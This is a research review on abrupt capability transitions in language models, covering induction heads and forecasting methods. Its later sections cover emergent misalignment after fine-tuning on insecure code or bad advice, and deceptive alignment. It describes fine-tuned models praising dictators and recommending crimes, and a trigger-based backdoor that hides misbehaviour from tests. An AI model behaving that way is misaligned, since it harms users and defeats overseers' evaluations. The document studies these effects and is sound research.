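The best-known abrupt transition in language-model training is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). These are the heads that formed in the fourth stage of Hoogland and colleagues' small language model. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Okafor" then records that "Dr" came before.
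2. At the second "Dr", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position that records "Dr" as its previous token, and finds "Okafor".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

The usual test gives the model 50 random tokens and then repeats them in the same order, so knowledge of language doesn't help. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token that followed the current one the first time. In Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, Howe found a best score of 0.019 after 1.07 billion tokens of training and 0.93 at the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion. The smallest model later lost part of the ability, and its score fell to 0.36.

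Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. The timing supports this claim. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, found that in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, in-context learning on real text appeared at almost the same time as the induction heads. Removing heads gives more direct evidence about copying. In the smallest model Dong tested, removing either the previous-token head or the induction head shortly after the circuit formed destroyed the model's ability to copy. In larger models at the end of training, removing any single head did not have this effect, because other heads could do the same job.

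The link is weaker for few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that a different group of attention heads, called function vector heads, is responsible for it. Dong found that the ability to learn new labels from examples appeared about five times as far into training as induction heads did. The timing of induction heads therefore does not predict when every kind of in-context learning will appear.

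### Predicting the time before training starts

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of texts per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per text). They found that induction heads start to form after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates. With a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With a batch of 512, it gives about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the transition forward when we count updates, but delay it when we count tokens. The number of weights made no significant difference.

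Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Individual predictions can still have sizeable errors even with such a high correlation over so wide a range. The times varied little when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the set-ups with two more random seeds.

The data also affect whether induction heads form at all. On natural text, they never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. In further experiments, formation depended on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recurred and how reliably the first token predicted the second. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts slow formation. In the formula above, longer contexts reduce the number of updates but increase the number of tokens, so part of the disagreement may come from measuring in different units.

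This formula lets us predict, before training starts, when a model will gain the capability, without any account of attractors. But the prediction is the same for every run with the same batch and context sizes, and the formula covers only this capability.

### Smooth scores and sudden jumps

Before trying to forecast a jump, we should check that the model really changes abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with the same probability, independently of the others, and the score counts only answers that are completely correct:

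| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers correct | Fifty-token answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

As accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.8 to 0.95, success on ten-token answers rises from 11% to 60%. On fifty-token answers, success stays close to zero for most of that improvement and then climbs steeply. Someone who tracked the accuracy per token would anticipate the change.

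Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found a similar gap in small transformers trained on tasks such as sorting and arithmetic. The log-probability of the correct answer reached the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. At that midpoint, the models usually got between 0% and 15% of the answers right, so the smoother score can show progress while a model is still unable to do the task.

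Some changes remain abrupt even when measured on a continuous score. Howe also measured how much repetition helped the Pythia models predict random tokens, using log-probability, which registers even slight improvements. Between the same two checkpoints, the advantage rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats (units of natural logarithm), so repetition went from making the correct token about 2% more probable to making it about 16,000 times more probable.

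### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Random seeds can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of seeds to train transformers of different sizes to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not.

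Two clusters of results can create a jump. Suppose failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 90%. If 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, the average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a sudden breakthrough, success at both sizes or failure at both, depending on the seeds.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token in the answer. That loss changes continuously as the model improves, so the clusters are not just an effect of counting only perfect answers. There was also a real threshold in model size. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, and two clear clusters appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied the width instead. Above that minimum, the chance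 of success rose gradually.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models, and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 80 random resets for each mixture. For the 0.5-billion-weight model, nearly all runs scored close to 0% when MMLU questions made up 5% of the data. At 10%, the scores split into two clusters, and above 20%, all runs scored around 25% (the level of guessing) or higher. The 1.5-billion-weight model's scores did not split at 10%.

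A score near 0% on a four-way choice means the model isn't giving valid answers. Much of this split therefore reflects the answer format rather than knowledge. The loss also formed two clusters at 10%, with strong statistical support. But the runs shared nearly all their pretrained weights, so they show less variation than independent pretraining might.

These experiments compare models after training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracks models during training, using ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights. Capabilities appeared suddenly and at random times, when the model learned the attention patterns a task needed. If the outcome depends on the seed, a formula based on batch size and data can give at most a probability or an average time, and a more precise forecast needs a signal from inside the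 run.

### A collapse that precedes every hard task

Billa tested several such signals in six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each learned eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, including copying, sorting and multiplication. A task counted as learned once accuracy had stayed at least 50% for three checkpoints in a row.

The most promising signal was RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions the network's internal activity occupies. Billa ran 200 examples of a task through the network, collected the activations in the final layer, and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. If p is each singular value's share of their total, then

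RankMe = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Two equal singular values give a RankMe of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

RankMe fell sharply and then recovered for every task, with the collapse coming in the first 200 to 1,000 steps. Billa calls a measure a precursor if its characteristic change comes before the network learns the task. On addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the three hard tasks, the smallest network gave these results:

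| Measure | Hard cases in which it changed first | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | none reported |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 8 of 8 | very noisy |
| Rank of the gradient covariance | 8 of 8 | noisy |
| Effective rank of the gradients | 3 of 8 (38%) | changes too late |
| Local learning coefficient | none | no distinct change |

With three random seeds and all six networks, RankMe came first in all 54 combinations of hard task, network and seed. (One of Billa's other tables gives a rate of 89% for two of the larger networks.)

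These scores mostly reflect how early each measure changes. The smallest network learned to copy five tokens by step 700 but took until step 6,900 to multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit one, while RankMe collapsed at about the same time for both tasks. At the middle level of difficulty, the end of the learning-rate warm-up would also be a perfect precursor by Billa's definition, because it came at step 1,000 in every run and all six networks learned the three hard tasks after that. The effective rank of the gradients did not reach its minimum until between steps 5,700 and 9,400, which is enough to explain its lower score.

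A useful signal would predict which tasks the network will learn, or when. Billa acknowledges that RankMe does not predict the order of learning among the easy tasks or among the hard ones. Billa claims that it shows whether a capability is coming, but the experiments barely test this because the networks learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and network. The exceptions were a run that stopped early and the hardest multiplication level in the smallest network, which never reached 50%. Billa reports the collapse for every task in every network, but leaves the multiplication case out when calculating how often RankMe came first.

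The Pythia models provide a clearer example of a false alarm, because the same signal came before success in one model and failure in another. Billa looked for a task that the models learned late and found logical deduction, which requires working out the order of several objects. In the model with 2.8 billion weights, RankMe for this task reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, but accuracy was 0% until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% only at step 143,000. In the model with 410 million weights, RankMe also reached its minimum at step 32, and the two minimum values were similar (6.8 and 7.8), but accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

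Billa describes the larger model's result as a gap of about 49,000 steps between signal and behaviour. This seems to run from the recovery at step 1,000 to step 50,000, when the model still got three-quarters of the questions wrong. The paper does not give the number of deduction questions, so we cannot tell how precise these percentages are. (A separate set of 26 syllogisms was one of seven standard tests, which showed no advance signal.)

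The definition of success also matters. If a task counts as learned when the log-probability is halfway to its final value, the change in RankMe came first in only 22% of the hard cases in the network with 85 million weights. Billa reasonably prefers accuracy because it measures what the network can do, but a precursor of a smooth process should not depend so heavily on how we define success.

Billa's probes are a better test of whether a network contains information before it can use it. At checkpoints where the network still failed a task, a linear classifier could often read the correct tokens from its hidden activity. For two-digit addition in the smallest network, the classifier got 75% of tokens right, while the network got 43% of whole answers right. But 75% per token amounts to about 42% of three-digit answers, so there may be no gap. For copying five tokens, the classifier's 81%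 per token corresponds to about 35% of whole answers, while the network got none right. In that task, the information seems to appear before the network can use it, although such a classifier can also learn some tasks from a network with random weights.

### An alarm tested on runs that could not succeed

Howe used a more specific signal, the previous-token head that an induction head relies on. In the first experiment, Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their seeds. Another ten had two layers but trained on a version of the language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer, so none of these 15 could develop induction heads.

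The alarm went off when the previous-token score reached 0.10. The event to be predicted was a copying advantage of at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. In the 30 ordinary runs, the event came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. The rank correlation between alarm and event times was 0.977. None of the 15 blocked runs triggered an alarm.

An alarm based on the training loss ordered the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. The alarm triggers only when the loss reaches that threshold, so a method that extrapolated the loss curve might give more warning.

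Howe used half the ordinary runs to choose an interval, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on the other half. This interval is about a sixth as wide as the spread of event times, so the signal adds a good deal to what the settings alone could predict. Howe then fixed the rule and tried it on new set-ups. The last test used a revised rule based on a ratio:

| Test | Events inside the interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
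|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The revision was necessary because the number of steps between alarm and event depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size, 2.35 times. Across 80 runs, the event came at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, a ratio for which Howe has no explanation. The revised rule predicts an event between 1.11 and 1.36 times that step, so if the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the model should gain the ability between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This rule works under more conditions, but its interval is much wider.

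Howe also designed a language to make the alarm fail. In this language, the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition, so previous-token heads are useful on their own. The alarm went off in all ten runs that could not develop induction heads. A second rule, which Howe had prepared in advance, also required an early improvement in copying. It gave no false alarms in those runs and a median lead of 1,900 steps in the ten runs that did develop induction heads.

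The trap shows that the choice of blocked runs matters, because a part that several circuits share may form for reasons unrelated to the capability being forecast. The combined rule has a good record, but even zero false alarms in 33 similar runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The models in these tests had at most two layers, and Howe, the paper's only author, recorded the predictions in his own public repository rather than with a third party. The order of events carries over to larger models. In Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another public family, the previous-token head formed before the ability to copy. These models provide almost no test of the timing, though, because each family has few comparable runs.

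### The nucleation rate law

Dong claims to explain the delay between a precursor and a capability, and to predict it. The explanation borrows from nucleation, the process that starts a crystal when enough molecules in a liquid happen to line up. Dong supposes that a capability needs K parts, such as attention heads, and that the last ones must fall into place together because an incomplete circuit earns nothing. The rate at which circuits form is then

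J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D

- N is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as heads not committed to other work.
- ν is how often training makes an attempt.
- σ(c) is the strength of the incentive, which depends on the share c of the training data that rewards the capability. Below a minimum share it is zero.
- β is the cost of each additional part. With β = 0.23, each part makes the expected wait about 1.26 times as long.
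- D is the rate at which circuits break down.

Dong used parity tasks to test the idea that an incomplete circuit gives no benefit. In these tasks, a network must determine whether the number of ones among K chosen bits is odd or even, and knowing all but one of the bits gives no information about the answer. Dong taught networks some of the parts first and measured how long they took to learn the rest. When three parts were missing, the median was 4,550 steps for three-part circuits, 6,225 for four-part circuits and 5,412 for five-part circuits. Learning time therefore depended mainly on the number of missing parts and much less on the size of the circuit.

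Such measurements can easily go wrong. In another task, networks had to add several earlier tokens, and they learned to add four faster than three. Dong found that with three or more tokens, the networks were using a shortcut that needed only two, and withdrew those results as measurements of how much training each additional part requires.

To predict when a capability will appear, Dong compares a one-part precursor with a K-part circuit. If everything else in the rate law cancels, the circuit takes e^(β(K−1)) times as long to form as the precursor. Dong estimated this ratio as 1.241 for induction from five Pythia models, then used the same value to predict when induction would appear in six others. For example, if the precursor, a previous-token head, forms at step 600, induction should appear at about step 745. All six predictions were within 25% of the measured time, with a median error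 of 5%. OLMo-1B, from a different model family, had a ratio of 1.244.

This test is weaker than it appears. Five of the six models were versions of Pythia trained on data with duplicates removed, and the sixth was a larger Pythia. Howe found that all five Pythia models in his sample made the transition at the same public checkpoint, and Aoyama and colleagues found that model size has no significant effect on the timing. A forecast that reused the average time from Dong's first five models might therefore have done about as well. Dong compared the precursor with 200 randomly chosen heads, which predicted much less accurately, but that comparison does not test the simpler forecast.

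The public checkpoints are also far apart. Dong dates each event by when its score crosses 0.5, interpolating between checkpoints. Howe measured a previous-token score of only 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, and induction had already formed by the next checkpoint. If Dong's scores behave the same way, both crossings fall between the same two checkpoints, so nobody could have used the first to predict the second in time. Interpolation would also largely determine the ratio of the two crossing times, which could not be much more than 2. Dong's simpler version avoids this problem by using one attention score at step 512, when copying was still at its baseline. Its median error was 12.8%.

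Howe's ratio of 1.19 is close to 1.241, but it does not replicate Dong's result because Howe used different thresholds, which can change the ratio. His runs also raise a problem for the theory behind the rate law. Dong treats the network as waiting in a metastable state, a region where the weights stay for a long time until batch noise carries them out. The escape time should then be memoryless, meaning that a network that has waited a thousand steps is no more likely to escape on the next step than one that has just started waiting. Dong saw nearly memoryless waits in the hardest artificial tasks.

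In Howe's first experiment, the wait from alarm to event was always between 825 and 1,125 steps. If the wait were memoryless with the same median of 975 steps, it would be under 150 steps in a tenth of runs and over 3,200 in another tenth. Induction heads in these models therefore seem to form by steady growth that is hidden at first, as in the linear networks, rather than by a chance escape from a basin. Dong allows for such regular waits when the barrier is low, but the derivation of the ratio assumes that waits are memoryless. It also assumes that the weights explore the metastable region thoroughly before leaving it, which Dong says nobody has proved for transformers.

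Dong's experiments on training data give stronger evidence that researchers can control whether induction appears. Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. None of 12 runs developed induction when these passages made up 26% or less of the mixture, but four of five did at 28%. Larger batches did not help when the share was too low. These thresholds are specific to a set-up that processes far fewer tokens than normal pretraining, in which Pythia models develop induction heads from ordinary text.

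The complete rate law is less reliable near such a threshold. Dong measured the effects of several factors separately and then predicted the results of three new combinations. Two predictions were off by 8.4% and 1.3%, but the third, which was closest to the threshold, was off by 112%. The value of β also varies, from about 0.23 for induction in Pythia to at least 2.4 in the parity tasks, so researchers have to measure it for each kind of system.

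For an unfamiliar capability they would also need K. Dong counts the parts by removing heads one at a time just after the capability has appeared, which is too late for a first forecast. Howe's method similarly requires knowing which circuit comes first and being able to train models in which the capability cannot form. Researchers could do this work in small models before a large training run, but if a capability appears only in the largest model, they have no earlier example from which to learn its parts or its precursor.

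## Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Copying has a correct answer, so Howe could identify the training step at which a model learned it. A disposition, such as a readiness to give harmful advice, is harder to measure because it can show up in many kinds of answer. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that such a disposition can appear as a side effect of narrow training, which they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code, it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. If many kinds of narrow training lead to the same harmful disposition, that disposition might be an attractor.

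### From insecure code to harmful advice

The training set had 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw and no warning about it. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to rate itself out of 100. It gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment, which prompted them to look further.

They then asked open-ended questions, such as how to make money fast. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was coherent. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate depends heavily on the questions. On a set of 48 questions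 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control experiments. One model was trained on secure answers to the same requests. Another was trained on the insecure answers, but the requests asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Neither model became misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause misalignment. The number of examples also mattered, since training on 500 had little effect.

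Later results vary widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Betley and colleagues' code. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational code did so 4.5–8.0% of the time, so the educational code did not work as a control here, although it had for GPT-4o.

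In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison across eight models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on harmless answers to the same prompts, and these showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in how much they deceived, discriminated or gave dangerous instructions. The term "misaligned" may therefore cover several dispositions.

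*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning undoes the model's safety training, making it behave more like the original text predictor. Two findings suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Betley and colleagues' model refused harmful requests much more often than a jailbroken model, one whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misaligned models resembled their pretrained versions only weakly. Across questions, the correlation between their harmlessness scores averaged about 0.3.

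### A sudden turn in a small adapter

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reported an abrupt transition during this kind of training. To make it easier to study, they limited training to a rank-1 adapter. This method leaves an existing weight matrix W fixed and adjusts only two vectors, a and b:

new W = W + s b aᵀ

For an input x, the adapter adds the vector b to the output, scaled by a fixed factor s and by the dot product of x with a second vector, a. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reuses a previously released configuration with one adapter in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The adapter's two vectors contain about 19,000 numbers in total, compared with 14 billion weights in the model.

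Turner and colleagues measured how sharply the path of an adapter vector bends. At each step, they compared the direction back to the vector's position a few steps earlier with the direction forward to its position a few steps later. The cosine of the angle between these directions is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and 1 if it doubles back. They found a turn within a narrow window of steps and linked it to a rapid change in behaviour.

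Such a turn can happen without the weights moving between attractors. The adapter multiplies two sets of trainable weights, as a two-layer linear network does. In those networks, the weights can change direction sharply as they leave a saddle, even though the same minima attract them throughout. The measure also uses weights from a few steps later, so anyone monitoring a run would see the turn only after a short delay.

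### An attempt to reproduce the transition

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice, with 6,000 examples of each. Some runs went from harmful to safe and back to harmful, and others used the opposite order. The researchers tried both a rank-1 adapter and a much larger set of rank-32 adapters.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment. Training on 40 safe examples then sharply reduced the rate of misaligned answers, and further harmful training did not raise it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again after realignment. The difference in length therefore largely explains why realignment was so fast and lasting, but it does not explain the original misalignment.

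Rao and colleagues also have separate evidence against the transition. In the first harmful phase, the rank-1 adapter turned sharply near step 200, much as Turner and colleagues had reported, but they found no match between this turn and the rate of misalignment. In later phases, the single turn disappeared and the adapter's path bent repeatedly, whether the data were harmful or safe.

The two set-ups were close but not identical:

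| | Configuration released by Turner and colleagues | Rank-1 runs by Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Scaling factor s | 512 (256 in their paper) | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Examples per step | 16 | about 8 |

With half as many examples per step, the same step number corresponds to half the data. Rao and colleagues also describe tracking adapters in the attention layers, whereas the released adapter is in a feed-forward layer, so they may have followed a different vector. The later phases are also a different kind of test because they begin with an already trained adapter, so the turn that occurs when a new adapter first grows need not happen again.

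Another problem is that Rao and colleagues compare the turn in a rank-1 run with misalignment rates from a rank-32 run, though they may simply have cited the wrong graph. They say that they saved a checkpoint every five steps and tested every 25th one. Taken literally, this means one test every 125 steps, which is too infrequent to time an abrupt change, although they report some results at shorter intervals. They do not report repeating the runs with other random seeds.

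Both groups produced misalignment and saw a sharp turn early in training. They disagree about whether the turn marks the onset of misalignment, which is a narrower conflict than the title *An Emergent Mirage* suggests. Settling it would require repeating the original configuration with several seeds and testing behaviour every few steps. For now, the turn is not a reliable signal that misalignment has begun.

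### What a gradient peak can warn of

Turner and colleagues also saw a peak in the gradient norm. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changed well after this peak. They measured the change with order parameters, which in physics are a few quantities that distinguish one phase of a system from another. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that choosing such quantities normally takes intuition and prior knowledge, and proposes automatic statistical detection instead. Arnold and Lörch described their order parameters in plain English and had a language model score answers on them. This let them compare the change in alignment with other changes, such as in how long-winded the answers were.

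If the gradient norm peaks before the model's behaviour changes, developers could in principle stop the run in time. But the gradient norm measures how strongly the training data push on the weights, whatever the data contain. A network that is quickly learning to give good medical advice may have a large gradient too. By the standard that Howe applied to induction heads, the peak would count as a warning of misalignment only if it were absent from harmless runs that learn equally fast, which its timing in a harmful run cannot show.

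The available controls suggest that spikes in the gradient norm are not specific to harmful data. In Rao and colleagues' alternating runs, the norm spiked both when the data changed from harmful to safe and when it changed back, so an alarm based on spikes would also have gone off when the developers began to repair the model. The norm was generally lower during safe training, but this too may depend on the dataset.

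Nadaf tested an even earlier signal, the direction of the first training step. For each of 75 groups of questions, he calculated how much this step would raise the probability of a harmful answer relative to a safe one. This value predicted how that difference would change over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. The insecure and educational versions used the same code, but the insecure version gave a larger value in 69% of the groups.

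But training on educational code also raised the relative probability of harmful answers. A first training step on ordinary, harmless chat pointed more strongly towards harmful answers than a first step on insecure code did. Nadaf concludes that the signal mainly predicts how easily training changes the model's answers to a given question. So it forecasts which answers will change but is a poor warning sign of misalignment.

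Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, made a related prediction without any training steps. They measured how far the original model's internal activity on each of 822 user prompts was from its average activity on the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to nearby prompts than to distant ones. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

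This method makes a real forecast without an account of attractors. It is less precise for individual prompts than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. They also report results from the layer that worked best in each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The method predicts where misalignment will be strongest, but not the training step at which it will begin.

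### Why the general solution may be easier

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) come closest to an attractor claim in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They ask why a model trained on bad medical advice does not just learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. Such a narrow solution exists, and they reached it by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

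Without the penalty, training finds the general solution, in which the model gives harmful answers on many subjects. Soligo and colleagues argue that this solution is more efficient, because it achieves a lower loss for a change of a given size, and more stable, because disturbing it raises the loss less.

A model with two weights shows how efficiency can matter. Suppose the harmfulness of medical answers is 2u + v and the harmfulness of all other answers is 2u. Weight u therefore affects every subject, while v affects only medicine. If the training data call for a medical harmfulness of 1, the loss is

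½(2u + v − 1)²

The narrow solution, u = 0 and v = 1, fits the data perfectly. However, gradient descent with a small learning rate, starting from zero, ends at u = 0.4 and v = 0.2. This solution fits equally well and is closer to the starting point, at a distance of 0.45 rather than 1. It also gives non-medical answers a harmfulness of 0.8, although the training data contain no non-medical answers. A penalty on changes to non-medical answers makes the narrow solution the only minimum.

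Efficiency alone does not make the general solution an attractor. In this example, every point on the line 2u + v = 1 is a minimum, so weights that start at the narrow solution stay there once the penalty is removed. With a little weight decay, they would move along the line towards the general solution, as in the two-weight example of grokking. Efficiency can therefore explain where training goes from the pretrained weights, but moving the weights out of the narrow solution requires something else, such as weight decay.

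The stability claim resembles the claim that training favours flat minima, and the rescaling objection applies to it too, since doubling one of a rank-1 adapter's two vectors and halving the other leaves its output unchanged. Nadaf measured the curvature of a behavioural loss in the original model, along directions in weight space derived from the updates that had made other copies misaligned. The loss rose quadratically along all of these directions, and its total curvature along them was about seven times that along random directions. This rules out misalignment spreading along a completely flat direction in this model. It does not test Soligo and colleagues' claim directly, because Nadaf measured the curvature before fine-tuning.

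Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues searched for less harmful solutions by changing the learning-rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, and looked for a run that had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another. With at least 200 test questions, the largest alignment advantage they found in such a pair was only about 4 points out of 100. Lower training loss generally came with worse alignment. They note that the runs may have reached one minimum or several that produce the same behaviour. Either way, none of the schedules led to the narrow solution.

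Continued training can also undo attempts to block the general solution. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained internal features associated with misalignment. This worked well for one pass over the data, but misalignment eventually returned with further training. An attractor would explain this, but so would the model gradually learning to produce the same answers using other features. Tracking the weights alone would not distinguish these explanations, because different weights can produce the same disposition.

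Broad misalignment can sometimes be avoided without making the narrow task harder. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares two penalties in a related setting, in which a model learns from examples written by another model. The strongest KL penalty reduced the misaligned rate from 29.6% to 3.6%, but lowered task accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. A penalty that limited drift in one monitored direction reduced the rate to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. The KL penalty therefore lowered accuracy partly by restricting changes unrelated to misalignment.

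### One harmful solution or several

The case for a misalignment attractor would be stronger if different datasets led to the same change inside the model. In earlier work, Soligo and colleagues found this in models fine-tuned on several kinds of harmful advice. They compared each model's activations on misaligned and aligned responses to find a "misalignment direction", and the cosine similarity between these directions was mostly above 0.8.

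Li and colleagues found a similar result in Olmo-3.1-32B for medical and financial advice, with an average similarity of 0.77, but the average between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. They then removed the insecure-code model's direction from the model trained on medical advice. This raised the misaligned rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. If both models had reached the same general solution, removing the insecure-code direction should also have reduced misalignment.

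The format of the data may account for much of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%. Similar kinds of conversation may therefore share a solution, but there is little evidence that all harmful training leads to it.

### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

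Some arguments about AI risk assume that training favours certain dispositions regardless of the path the weights take. Evan Hubinger examined this assumption in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A deceptively aligned model has a goal that its developers did not intend, but behaves well during training to avoid being modified. It may pursue that goal after deployment.

Hubinger considers training with high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each model learns first. Predicting a model's disposition then requires knowing the order in which it acquires its goals and its understanding of training. If path dependence is low, the runs end with much the same kind of model, so the main question is which solution training favours overall. Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is a risk in both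 cases. In the low-dependence case, he reasons that a great many goals would give a model a reason to behave well during training, and that training can select the simplest of them.

Emergent misalignment is relevant to the premise that different training paths lead to the same disposition. The learning-rate experiment supports this premise for one model and one dataset. Rao and colleagues' alternating runs support it more weakly, because after they matched answer lengths, the model became misaligned again despite a period of safe training. Li and colleagues' results on data format don't count for or against the premise, because path dependence concerns different outcomes from the same data.

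All these models also started from pretrained weights, which restrict which solutions fine-tuning can reach. Even so, fine-tuned BERT models that differed only in their random seed scored very differently on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. Low path dependence in one fine-tuning task therefore does not imply low path dependence in another, let alone in pretraining.

Soligo and colleagues' work bears on a second premise, that training favours the simpler or more efficient of two solutions. Which solution is more efficient depends on what the model has already learned. Nadaf found a shared set of internal directions for reckless and careful speakers in the original Qwen model. Adding activity along these directions, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn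 the narrow behaviour. The general solution may be easy to reach because pretraining had already built most of it. If so, runs that start from the same pretrained model could end up alike even if different pretraining would have made another disposition easier to learn.

The experiments offer almost no evidence for the premise specific to deceptive alignment, that a model with an unintended goal would behave well to protect it, because the training rewards harmful answers directly and the models give them openly. Betley and colleagues came closest when they trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem. But it had learned when to misbehave from its training examples and did not have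 to work out that hiding a goal would protect it.
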